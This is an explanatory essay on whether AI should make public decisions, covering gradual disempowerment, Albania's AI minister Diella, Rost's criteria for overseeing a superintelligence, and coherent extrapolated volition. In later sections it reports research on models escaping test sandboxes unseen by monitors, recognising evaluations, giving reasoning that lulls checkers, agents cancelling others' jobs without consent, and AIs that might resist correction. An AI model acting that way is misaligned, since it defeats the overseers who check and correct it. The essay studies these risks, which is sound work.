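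Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder. A state with good enough surveillance might also be able to stop a protest before it started. Jedlička's criticism is still a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But resistance can fail, and people's expectations can speed up delegation as well as slow it. For example, a government that believes its rival is about to put AI in charge of its army may do the same first.

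The notes argue that people can wait, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has begun, and they will have better AI to help them solve it. This is true of the research but less so of the politics, because strikes and protests work best while governments still need the people who take part. In the earlier example, the strikers could cut the government's revenue by 40% at the start and by 2.5% at the end.

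### How a limited mandate grows

A cautious government might give an AI only a limited, revocable mandate, such as settling claims on one compensation fund. Rost describes three ways such a mandate could still expand.

Parliament might voluntarily expand the AI's authority. If the AI settles claims in a week and the courts take two years, parliament has a good reason to let it handle pensions as well, and then tax disputes. Each transfer is democratic and may be sensible, but together they leave parliament with few decisions to make. If parliament handed over 5% of its remaining decisions each year, it would have about a fifth of the original number left after 30 years.

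A crisis could pass public decisions to the AI much faster. If several banks were about to collapse, the AI might freeze accounts it has no authority over. If this protected people's savings, few politicians would want to punish it, and parliament would probably pass a law approving what it had done. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who argues that governments' emergency powers repeatedly outgrew their original limits during the twentieth century.

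The mandate might also have unclear boundaries. To decide who gets money from the fund, the AI has to determine who owned a company, whether a marriage was valid and who inherits from a claimant who has died. It could end up ruling on company and family law without anyone giving it authority over those subjects. An AI that is good at spotting connections between policies would keep finding reasons to take on more of them.

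Each route needs its own safeguard. To prevent voluntary transfers, Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to amend. Rost also suggests agreeing rules for crises in advance and having an independent body decide where the boundaries lie. These safeguards could interfere with each other. If the constitution makes it hard to give the AI new powers lawfully, a government in an emergency is more likely to let it act unlawfully and sort out the law afterwards.

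The usual test for moving a decision to a higher level of government is whether lower levels can't handle it well. Rost points out that this test would hardly restrain an AI that was better than every human institution at almost everything, because the AI would pass almost every time. To limit the AI's role, people would have to be willing to keep some decisions for themselves even when the AI would decide better.

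The European Union already has a procedure for objecting to this sort of expansion. The European Commission must review a proposed law if national parliaments with at least a third of the votes object within eight weeks that the matter should be left to member states, but it may still go ahead. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, which includes strikes. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among national governments, so the procedure may have worked only because that support was already missing. Expanding the role of an AI with a record of success would be harder to stop.

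Rost nonetheless thinks better institutions might solve this problem, for example by letting courts enforce the limits of the mandate. The courts would have to do so even when the AI could show that breaking them would help.

### Albania's AI minister

The best-known attempt to put an AI in government shows that a government can give an AI a title without delegating real decisions to it. Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents from the Albanian government's website. Prime Minister Edi Rama then announced that it would manage and award all public tenders, and said this would make them completely free of corruption. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, the government gave no details of human oversight or of how it would stop anyone manipulating the system. Some Albanians predicted on social media that even Diella would become corrupt.

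Parliament approved Rama's cabinet on 18 September 2025, with Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence. In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that a year later Diella had no staff or budget of its own, and its role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

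Nobody had named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Without an answer, a company that lost a contract because of Diella would not know whom to sue.

Prosecutors have been investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They suspect its managers of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, notes that no court has convicted the suspects and that the tenders under investigation did not include Diella's development. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella to break the rules.

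The investigation also covers the kidnapping of a technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. In August 2025, he said that men had put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect the group that benefited from the tenders. An AI that judged every bid fairly wouldn't have protected him, and a right of appeal does little to help people who are afraid to use it.

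Rama has continued with the plan. 24 Orë's *Rama* reported on 11 November 2026 that he wanted AI to handle the whole procurement process. Six days later he presented a new procurement model and, according to a headline in Abc News' *Modeli i ri i prokurimeve publike*, promised that everything would go through Diella. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

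Albania doesn't yet have an AI ruling on anything important. The more immediate danger is that officials will make the decisions and people will think them impartial because they seem to come from the AI. An expert quoted in 24 Orë's summary similarly says that any such system depends on the people who build it, supply its data and check its results.

### Arbitration and courts

Private arbitration has gone further in practice, though in a much narrower range of cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided from documents without a hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI assesses the claims and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it and must sign it.

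A person can overrule the AI arbitrator before its judgment affects anyone, and the Wisconsin judges who used COMPAS in sentencing had a similar power. AI arbitration is also easier to abandon than an AI minister responsible for every tender, because two companies that dislike the AI arbitrator can choose a human one next time.

These safeguards could weaken without any change in the rules. Suppose an arbitrator reviews 500 drafts and finds nothing seriously wrong. She will probably read the next one faster, and her employer may ask why she needs a whole day for it. Each decision would still need her signature, but the AI would in effect be deciding the case.

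### What the public and experts think

Survey results seem to conflict on whether people want AI to govern. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help shape AI, found that 58% of people trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives and 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them. In a 2025 poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, 41% of likely US voters under 40 reportedly supported giving an advanced AI control over most public policy. But in a 2026 Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people said they would let AI make final decisions without supervision.

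These results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions are different. Someone who thinks her representative is a liar can trust a chatbot more than him and still not want it to write the laws. The gap between 58% and 37% suggests that many people feel this way. The Rasmussen figure also covers only younger voters. Someone who likes the idea of AI making policy may assume that people could still stop it, which the Rutgers question rules out.

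Public decisions could still pass to AI gradually despite low support for unsupervised AI, because nobody would have to vote for the final result. A voter might approve of AI checking benefit claims, later approve of it deciding the simple ones, and never face the question Rutgers asked.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. On average, they gave a related danger, "power centralization", an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations took no extra measures, and an 11% chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

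The experts were rating the risk that AI concentrates power and resources in particular groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems, not the chance that AI itself will rule. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy, so two experts who both answered 18% could have been imagining quite different events.

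The estimates may be too high because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 18% estimate also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 12% to 25%. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results.

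Experts thought that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers by more than half, from about 17% to 7%, but would cut the chance from power centralization by only about two-fifths. The comparison between risks is probably more informative than the exact percentages. One participant said that technical fixes alone won't reverse centralization, because the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

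The experts judged AI's users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks in general, and gave most of the responsibility for preventing harm to AI developers, governments and regulators. Preventing the concentration of power therefore means relying on some of the organisations that might gain it.

### Slowing the transfer of power

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring how much influence people still have. Governments could track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated new laws are. With such figures, the government in the opening example might have noticed the problem while it still had clerks. The figures wouldn't show how much delegation was too much, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding that threshold as an open research question.

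Governments could also require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax AI revenue heavily and use some of the money to keep people in key jobs. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only one country followed such rules, it might also fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in places where people had the least power.

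The notes propose giving everyone capital instead of an annual payment. The state would tax AI companies once to fund the scheme, then require people to invest the money and spend only the returns. This seems better than a basic income because people's income wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year. But they would still need a state willing to protect their property, so Kulveit's objection applies here too.

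Kulveit and colleagues also suggest giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. The nurse's delegate could read the thousands of pages behind a ruling on her claim and object within the hour, which no human lawyer could do. It might let her keep contesting decisions even when they became too fast and complicated for her to follow. But she would have to trust her delegate without being able to check it or the AI it was arguing against, and both might come from the same company.

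## Why people might be unable to check or overrule the adjudicator

To contest a verdict, a claimant has to find out why the AI reached it, show that it is wrong and get someone to change it. She may be unable to do any of these, even with an AI delegate's help.

Rost asks whether any system of government could keep a superintelligence answerable to people. The first case Rost considers is a favourable one, where the AI tries to fulfil the limited, revocable mandate described earlier. If the AI had goals of its own, no constitution would help much.

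Rost then applies six criteria, and compares the AI with an existing institution on each:

| Criterion | Question | Existing institution | Problem with a superintelligence | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in sentencing | No human can follow its reasoning | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its work | Contingent |
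| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It may be able to resist | Contingent, but disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | European Commission | It outperforms anyone who contests it | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels can't? | EU objection procedure | Its mandate tends to grow | Design |
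| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system | Design |

Contingent failures come from the limits of current technology, so better technology might fix them. For example, better tools for reading an AI's reasoning might restore accountability, and new technical methods might guarantee that people can shut the AI down. Design failures would remain even with better technology, but better institutions might fix them. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added layers of supervision and some redundancy, and they could similarly avoid depending on a single AI.

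Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory. Nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasons for it, or to contest an authority that is better than its critics at everything.

### Why overseers have to understand the work

Rost mainly argues that theories of government depend on rulers and the people they rule having roughly comparable minds. Philosophers haven't needed to state this assumption because it has always been true.

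John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can understand and assess the reasons for using it. Joseph Raz asked for less, holding that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. A patient can accept a doctor's authority without knowing any medicine, but she needs some way to tell whether the doctor's patients recover. Philip Pettit's idea of freedom also requires understanding, because people have to recognise an arbitrary decision to contest it.

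Oversight doesn't require equal knowledge. Few members of parliament could run a central bank, but they can still oversee one. Governments let central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. In return, the bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences, its governor has to answer questions in parliament, and politicians can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends.

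One of these checks can fail while the others still work. If the bank's minutes are too vague to be useful, a member of parliament can still see that inflation is 6% when the target is 2%, ask the governor why, and consult an economist about the answer. If the governor evades the question, parliament can press for a new governor.

Now suppose a superintelligence runs the bank. It publishes all its reasoning, but nobody can follow it. It answers every question, but the politicians can't tell a correct answer from one that merely sounds convincing. They can replace it, but they don't know whether it has done badly. All three checks fail because the overseers can't judge the work.

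Suppose there are three checks on the adjudicator, and each misses a serious mistake one time in five. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the same mistake one time in 125. If they always fail together, all three miss it one time in five, so having three is no better than having one.

Anyone could still look up the inflation rate, but to judge the AI, people would also need to know what inflation would have been under another policy. The AI might have changed the economy so much that only it could work this out. It could also predict which figures people would use to judge it and make sure those looked good. People would then need better figures, and Rost points out that the AI might be the only one able to tell whether the new figures measured what people cared about.

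Rost says that when the authority isn't a person, there is no equivalent to replacing staff. This seems too pessimistic, since a government might switch to another company's model more easily than it could dismiss a governor. But it would still have to know when to switch and whether the new model was any better.

### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

People may be unable to follow a decision because someone is hiding the reasons or because the reasons are too difficult for them to understand. In *State v. Loomis*, the case about the risk-assessment program COMPAS, the reasons were hidden.

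Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. COMPAS rated him as high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge cited the rating in ruling out probation. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report containing the scores included a warning that they weren't meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison.

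Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores while the developer kept its method secret. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other factors independently supported it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

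The developer could have answered the expert's question in a sentence. Rost describes COMPAS as a simple statistical model, so if a court or legislature had forced the company to publish it, Loomis's lawyers could have hired someone to explain it. A human judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read because of its length, but a diligent reader can get through it because she and the judge think in broadly the same way.

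People might have every record of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not understand why it reached its decision. Rost expects this to be normal. If the AI governs better than people because it can think in ways they can't, limiting it to reasoning they can follow would remove that advantage.

That doesn't quite follow, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. A superintelligence might likewise find solutions that nobody else could and give reasons that people could check. Rost accepts that legitimacy would no longer need new theory if hidden reasoning turns out to be the only problem. How much this helps depends on what the AI is deciding.

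### Appealing against a share

Suppose the adjudicator gives nothing to the official who delayed a dangerous launch by six months, and he appeals.

If the company that runs the AI hides its records, a court can order it to release them. The official might then discover that the AI had confused him with a colleague who had argued for an earlier launch. He could prove this with a few letters, and the court could correct his share.

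But the records might already be open. The AI has estimated how history would have gone in billions of cases without the delay, and its verdict depends on all of them together. The official can easily read the AI's three-page summary, but he can't tell whether it contains the real reasons or confirm the verdict with a quick calculation.

The appeal judges have the same difficulty. They can reverse the verdict, but they need some way of deciding when to. Suppose the AI gets 100 verdicts wrong out of 10,000, and the judges are only slightly better than chance at spotting its errors, objecting to 60% of the wrong verdicts and 40% of the right ones. If they reverse every verdict they object to, they correct 60 mistakes and make 3,960 new ones. Fewer verdicts would be wrong if they approved everything, but then no appeal would ever succeed.

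People could make the appeal more useful by keeping part of the decision for themselves. Much of a dispute over credit is about which rule to use, and people can understand that without knowing how billions of histories would have gone. The AI could report the official's share under several rules and let a legislature choose the rule. The AI would still control the facts, but it couldn't present a value judgment as a fact.

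They could also test the AI on questions with known answers. Researchers have measured the effects of some charity programmes by running them in some randomly chosen villages and not in others. If the AI could estimate those effects without seeing the results, people would have some reason to trust it, much as Raz's view requires. But the tests would cover small programmes with many comparable villages, while the official's case concerns a single event in world history. An AI that recognised the tests might also be more careful with them than with real claims.

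Even a court that knew the verdict was wrong would need the AI to accept the correction. Rost sees three ways to ensure this, none of them satisfactory. The AI might want to accept correction, but making sure it does is part of the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it wouldn't be the superintelligence that people appointed.

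Rost adds that the AI might choose to accept correction, because it could govern better if people trusted it. But it could stop accepting correction if it later concluded that it no longer needed their trust.

### Whether the test is rigged against AI

Rost took the criteria from democratic and republican theory, which require people to be able to understand and contest what their rulers do. Rost then defined the AI as far beyond human understanding, so a critic could fairly say that it was bound to fail them.

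Rost replies that every existing institution would also fail a rigged test, whereas they get mixed results on this one. Risk scores in sentencing partly fail on legitimacy, while central banks largely pass on accountability. This reply is weak because people staff or design all these institutions and can understand them, so the mixed results don't show that any superintelligence could pass.

Rost also makes a better argument by admitting what the criteria assume and asking, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI or with the theory. If people can't follow the AI's reasons, perhaps they should reject the AI, or perhaps philosophers should find a basis for legitimacy that doesn't require people to follow reasons. Rost's result is therefore mainly a list of what AI's defenders still have to supply, not a conclusive case against AI.

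The obvious candidate is to judge the AI purely by its results. Rost considers this the strongest case for AI government, but says that people would still need an independent standard for good results and a way to notice when the AI fell short. So someone who cares only about whether the shares are fair still has to find out whether they are. Rost's point answers the critic without relying on democratic theory, and it is especially strong in the official's case, where nobody can observe the result the AI is supposed to get right.

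The test is also strict because Rost would reject a proposal for failing any one of the six criteria, while accepting that existing institutions don't perfectly satisfy them all. People put up with those institutions because the alternatives seem worse, and they might reasonably put up with an AI for the same reason if they could compare it with the alternatives.

### How readable AI reasoning is now

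Current models offer evidence on whether developers can see the reasoning of existing systems, but they can't show whether a superintelligence's reasoning would be beyond human understanding.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. Developers typically have one advanced AI monitor another by reviewing its actions and this written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

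One of those properties is that models have needed to write things down to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, explains that AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

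AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. AISI tested a pre-launch version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

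Test cases are a less reliable check on an adjudicator if it can recognize them. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An adjudicator that did the same could tell real claims from tests, though it wouldn't necessarily cheat on the tests.

Written reasoning can also mislead its readers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked GPT-6 Astra for violations. The checker missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many cases the comparison covered, and in other research, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems. But the result suggests that a plausible explanation can sometimes make a checker less suspicious. The official's three-page summary might have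 the same effect on an appeal court.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

Researchers could instead look at what happens inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one AI to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of that activity. The method helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand,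 though they became more informative during training.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, had moved away from trying to understand them completely. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

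Hidden reasoning looks like a problem researchers can make progress on, even though models are currently getting harder to read. The tools for revealing it may help less when the reasoning is too complex for anyone to follow. If a verdict depends on billions of estimates, any description short enough for a human judge to read has to leave out nearly all of them.

### AIs that check one another

Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different goals could check each other. If three of them assessed the official's claim separately and one disagreed, the judges would know something might be wrong, even if they couldn't have found the mistake themselves. The dissenting AI could then point to the estimate it disputed, leaving the judges a much smaller question to answer.

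Developers may end up relying on AI checkers even if they don't want to. In a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders warned that AI could produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to leave the checking to other AIs, and any mistakes those AIs missed could affect the next generation of models.

The arrangement works only if the AIs make different mistakes. Exame reports that AISI is concerned models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Kolt has the same worry about an AI legislature and an AI court. Choosing models from rival companies would help, but companies don't always allow it. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process its models' full reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

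AIs may also leave the checking to each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It couldn't do both, so the models had to choose between the safety target and the cost target. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

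A single AI usually gave more weight to safety than a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single AI's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the two least capable. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

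Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across all the models from 24 points to 4. The evidence was weaker for the news task.

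Having the AIs review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one AI in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anyone's work.

A panel of AI judges could easily have the same problem. One might check the facts about the official, another the rule and a third the arithmetic, while none checked whether it made sense to give him nothing. But putting one AI in charge of the whole verdict would bring back the single authority the panel was meant to replace, and people would again have to check an AI they couldn't understand. The experiment isn't a direct test of Rost's proposal, because its agents all used the same model and worked towards a shared goal. Rival judges with different goals might search harder for each other's mistakes.

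Superintelligent AIs might also have little reason to protect people. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without getting a reputation as a thief. This challenges the hope that, if there are many superintelligences, the property rights and rule of law they need to deal with each other will protect humans too.

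AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds to confirm that they will keep a bargain, or jointly build another AI that they both trust. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. The supplement compares their position to that of mice in a city where the law gives the mice most of the property and requires the human residents to obey whatever the mice decide by running across a board. It predicts that the human residents would soon have almost all the power, whatever the law said.

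The comparison assumes that the AIs don't care about humans, while Rost assumes an AI that tries to carry out its mandate. Mice also didn't design the people in their city, as developers design AIs. If developers could make several AIs that each wanted to treat the official fairly, the AIs could catch many of each other's honest mistakes. But checking each other wouldn't make them care about him if they didn't already. Three AIs could make sure that each gave the others the shares it owed them, and still agree to give him nothing.

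Another approach is to keep AI from becoming much more capable than the people who oversee it. Mathur (2026), in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*, reports that OpenAI has called on AI companies to develop limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability. This would preserve the comparability that Rost thinks government depends on. But the adjudicator would lack some of the ability that made people want one, and every serious competitor would have to accept the same limits.

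Rost also suggests using a superintelligent authority only where people can judge it by its results. An AI that managed flood defences might qualify, because people can count the flooded houses and compare the number with earlier years. An AI that decided how much the official's delay contributed to humanity's survival would not qualify, because people could not check its answer this way.

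## Whether rule by a benevolent AI would still be objectionable

Suppose people could check the adjudicator and found that it cared about everyone and that its verdicts were right. Some would see no reason to object to its rule, while others think a ruler's kindness and wisdom don't settle whether it should rule.

### The case for letting an AI rule

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) rejects rule by experts but admits that democracy isn't obviously sensible. Nobody would hold a vote on how to treat a dying patient, and political decisions can also be matters of life and death. If an AI knew much better than voters how to prevent a famine, people might starve if the voters decided instead.

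A benevolent AI would also have no family to enrich or election to win. The main objection to AI rule rests on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, yet Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the kind of state he recommends. Luck (2024) quotes this remark in *Freedom, AI and God* but allows that Pettit may only have been stressing how badly humans handle power.

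An AI might also end conflicts that people can't settle themselves. Two countries that share a fishery may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by overfishing even though both would do better if both held back. An AI could set quotas and enforce them. A treaty could do the same, but each country would have to trust the other's inspectors, and an AI with no stake in the fishery might be easier to trust.

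### What people would want if they knew more

To rule well, the AI would need an idea of what is good for people, and its designers might give it the wrong one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for avoiding this, begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Fred's "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

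The AI would apply this idea to everyone and to much harder questions. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. This isn't a majority vote, so if 60% of people had a slight, confused preference for something and 10% were clearly and strongly against it, the 10% might prevail.

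The official who delayed the launch might hear the AI's reasons for his share and still disagree. Yudkowsky thinks a friend should accept that disagreement, because people are bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too ready to interfere for someone else's good. He would let an AI go further beyond a person's stated wishes, and he measures the distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to that person. Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as someone told him. Other conclusions might take him years of education to accept, and some he might never understand. Yudkowsky suggests that when an AI acts on such remote wishes, it should be more willing to prevent something than to bring something about.

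The programmers wouldn't have to get the method exactly right, because the AI would begin by working out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He thinks humanity would not be handing its future to an "external god", because the AI would act on people's own wishes.

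Even if an AI is benevolent, someone has to decide when to trust it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. But an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might well have stopped it, since even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge who could prevent a catastrophe could also block moral progress that people today would find shocking.

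The method of combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, discusses a version in which people's extrapolated selves bargain, and a randomly chosen person decides everything if they fail to agree. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority, who would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg, and says that anyone who might miss it, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. In any case, the article advises against trying the proposal with a first AI and recommends starting with one that performs limited tasks.

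Much of what people do, from saving money to studying physics, increases their control over their surroundings. If humanity's extrapolated wishes reflect this, a good future under superintelligence would need an AI that kept improving its understanding of those wishes and never put its own control first. But one of those wishes would probably be for people to stay in charge of their own future, and no ruler could grant that. Even a peaceful and generous AI government might therefore go against the wishes it was supposed to serve.

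It seems plausible, but not certain, that rule by a benevolent AI would still be objectionable. People willingly hand over control when they board a plane, and they might feel the same about a government that worked. But passengers expect to regain control when they land, whereas rule by an AI could be permanent.

### One AI for everyone, in simulation

There is some experimental evidence that one AI serving everybody can manage shared resources better than several AIs that each serve one person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a release, patients sharing a fully booked clinic, and groups sharing a food order or a trip. In every setting, there was not enough for everyone to get everything they asked for.

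The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study. In the separate-agent teams, the agents could send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | One agent per person, with extra guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
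| Code queue | Value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across the models tested on these tasks, the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

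The teams failed for different reasons. With a computing budget, many agents never acted, especially in large groups. In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. With group orders, an agent might check out before reading a message from someone else.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to government, because in those cases people kept their own agents and still did well. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. In the code queue, telling every Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priorities was enough. In the clinic, the agents needed better instructions about urgent patients. These results suggest that a shared rule can sometimes replace a single decision-maker.

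The experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI should govern. Paliskara and colleagues decided in advance what each job was worth, but people in a real society disagree about that. The single agent received every request directly and had no lasting power over anyone. The users were simulated, so none could resent a decision or refuse to comply.

A good total score can hide grounds for objection. In one finding, some models' agents stopped or cut back other people's computing jobs without the owners' agreement, between about four and seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The group got more done, but someone else's agent could have cancelled a researcher's work without her agreement.

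### A kind master is still a master

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if people were lucky, intelligent machines might keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said that he would like to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be a terrible outcome even if the owner were kind. Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in three premises:

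1. People should want to be free.
2. If people should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If people should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The argument relies on Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone could interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if nobody does. He calls interference arbitrary when the people affected have no control over it. A horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose can go where it likes, but it isn't free, because the rider can pull them at any moment.

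This is why the third premise doesn't depend on the AI doing anything wrong, since a dictator who interferes only for people's own good is still a dictator. Pettit makes a similar point about paternalism, where someone acts on their own view of another person's interests and dismisses that person's view as inferior. Coherent extrapolated volition is open to the same complaint whenever the AI overrules Fred on behalf of a wiser version of him that he wouldn't recognise.

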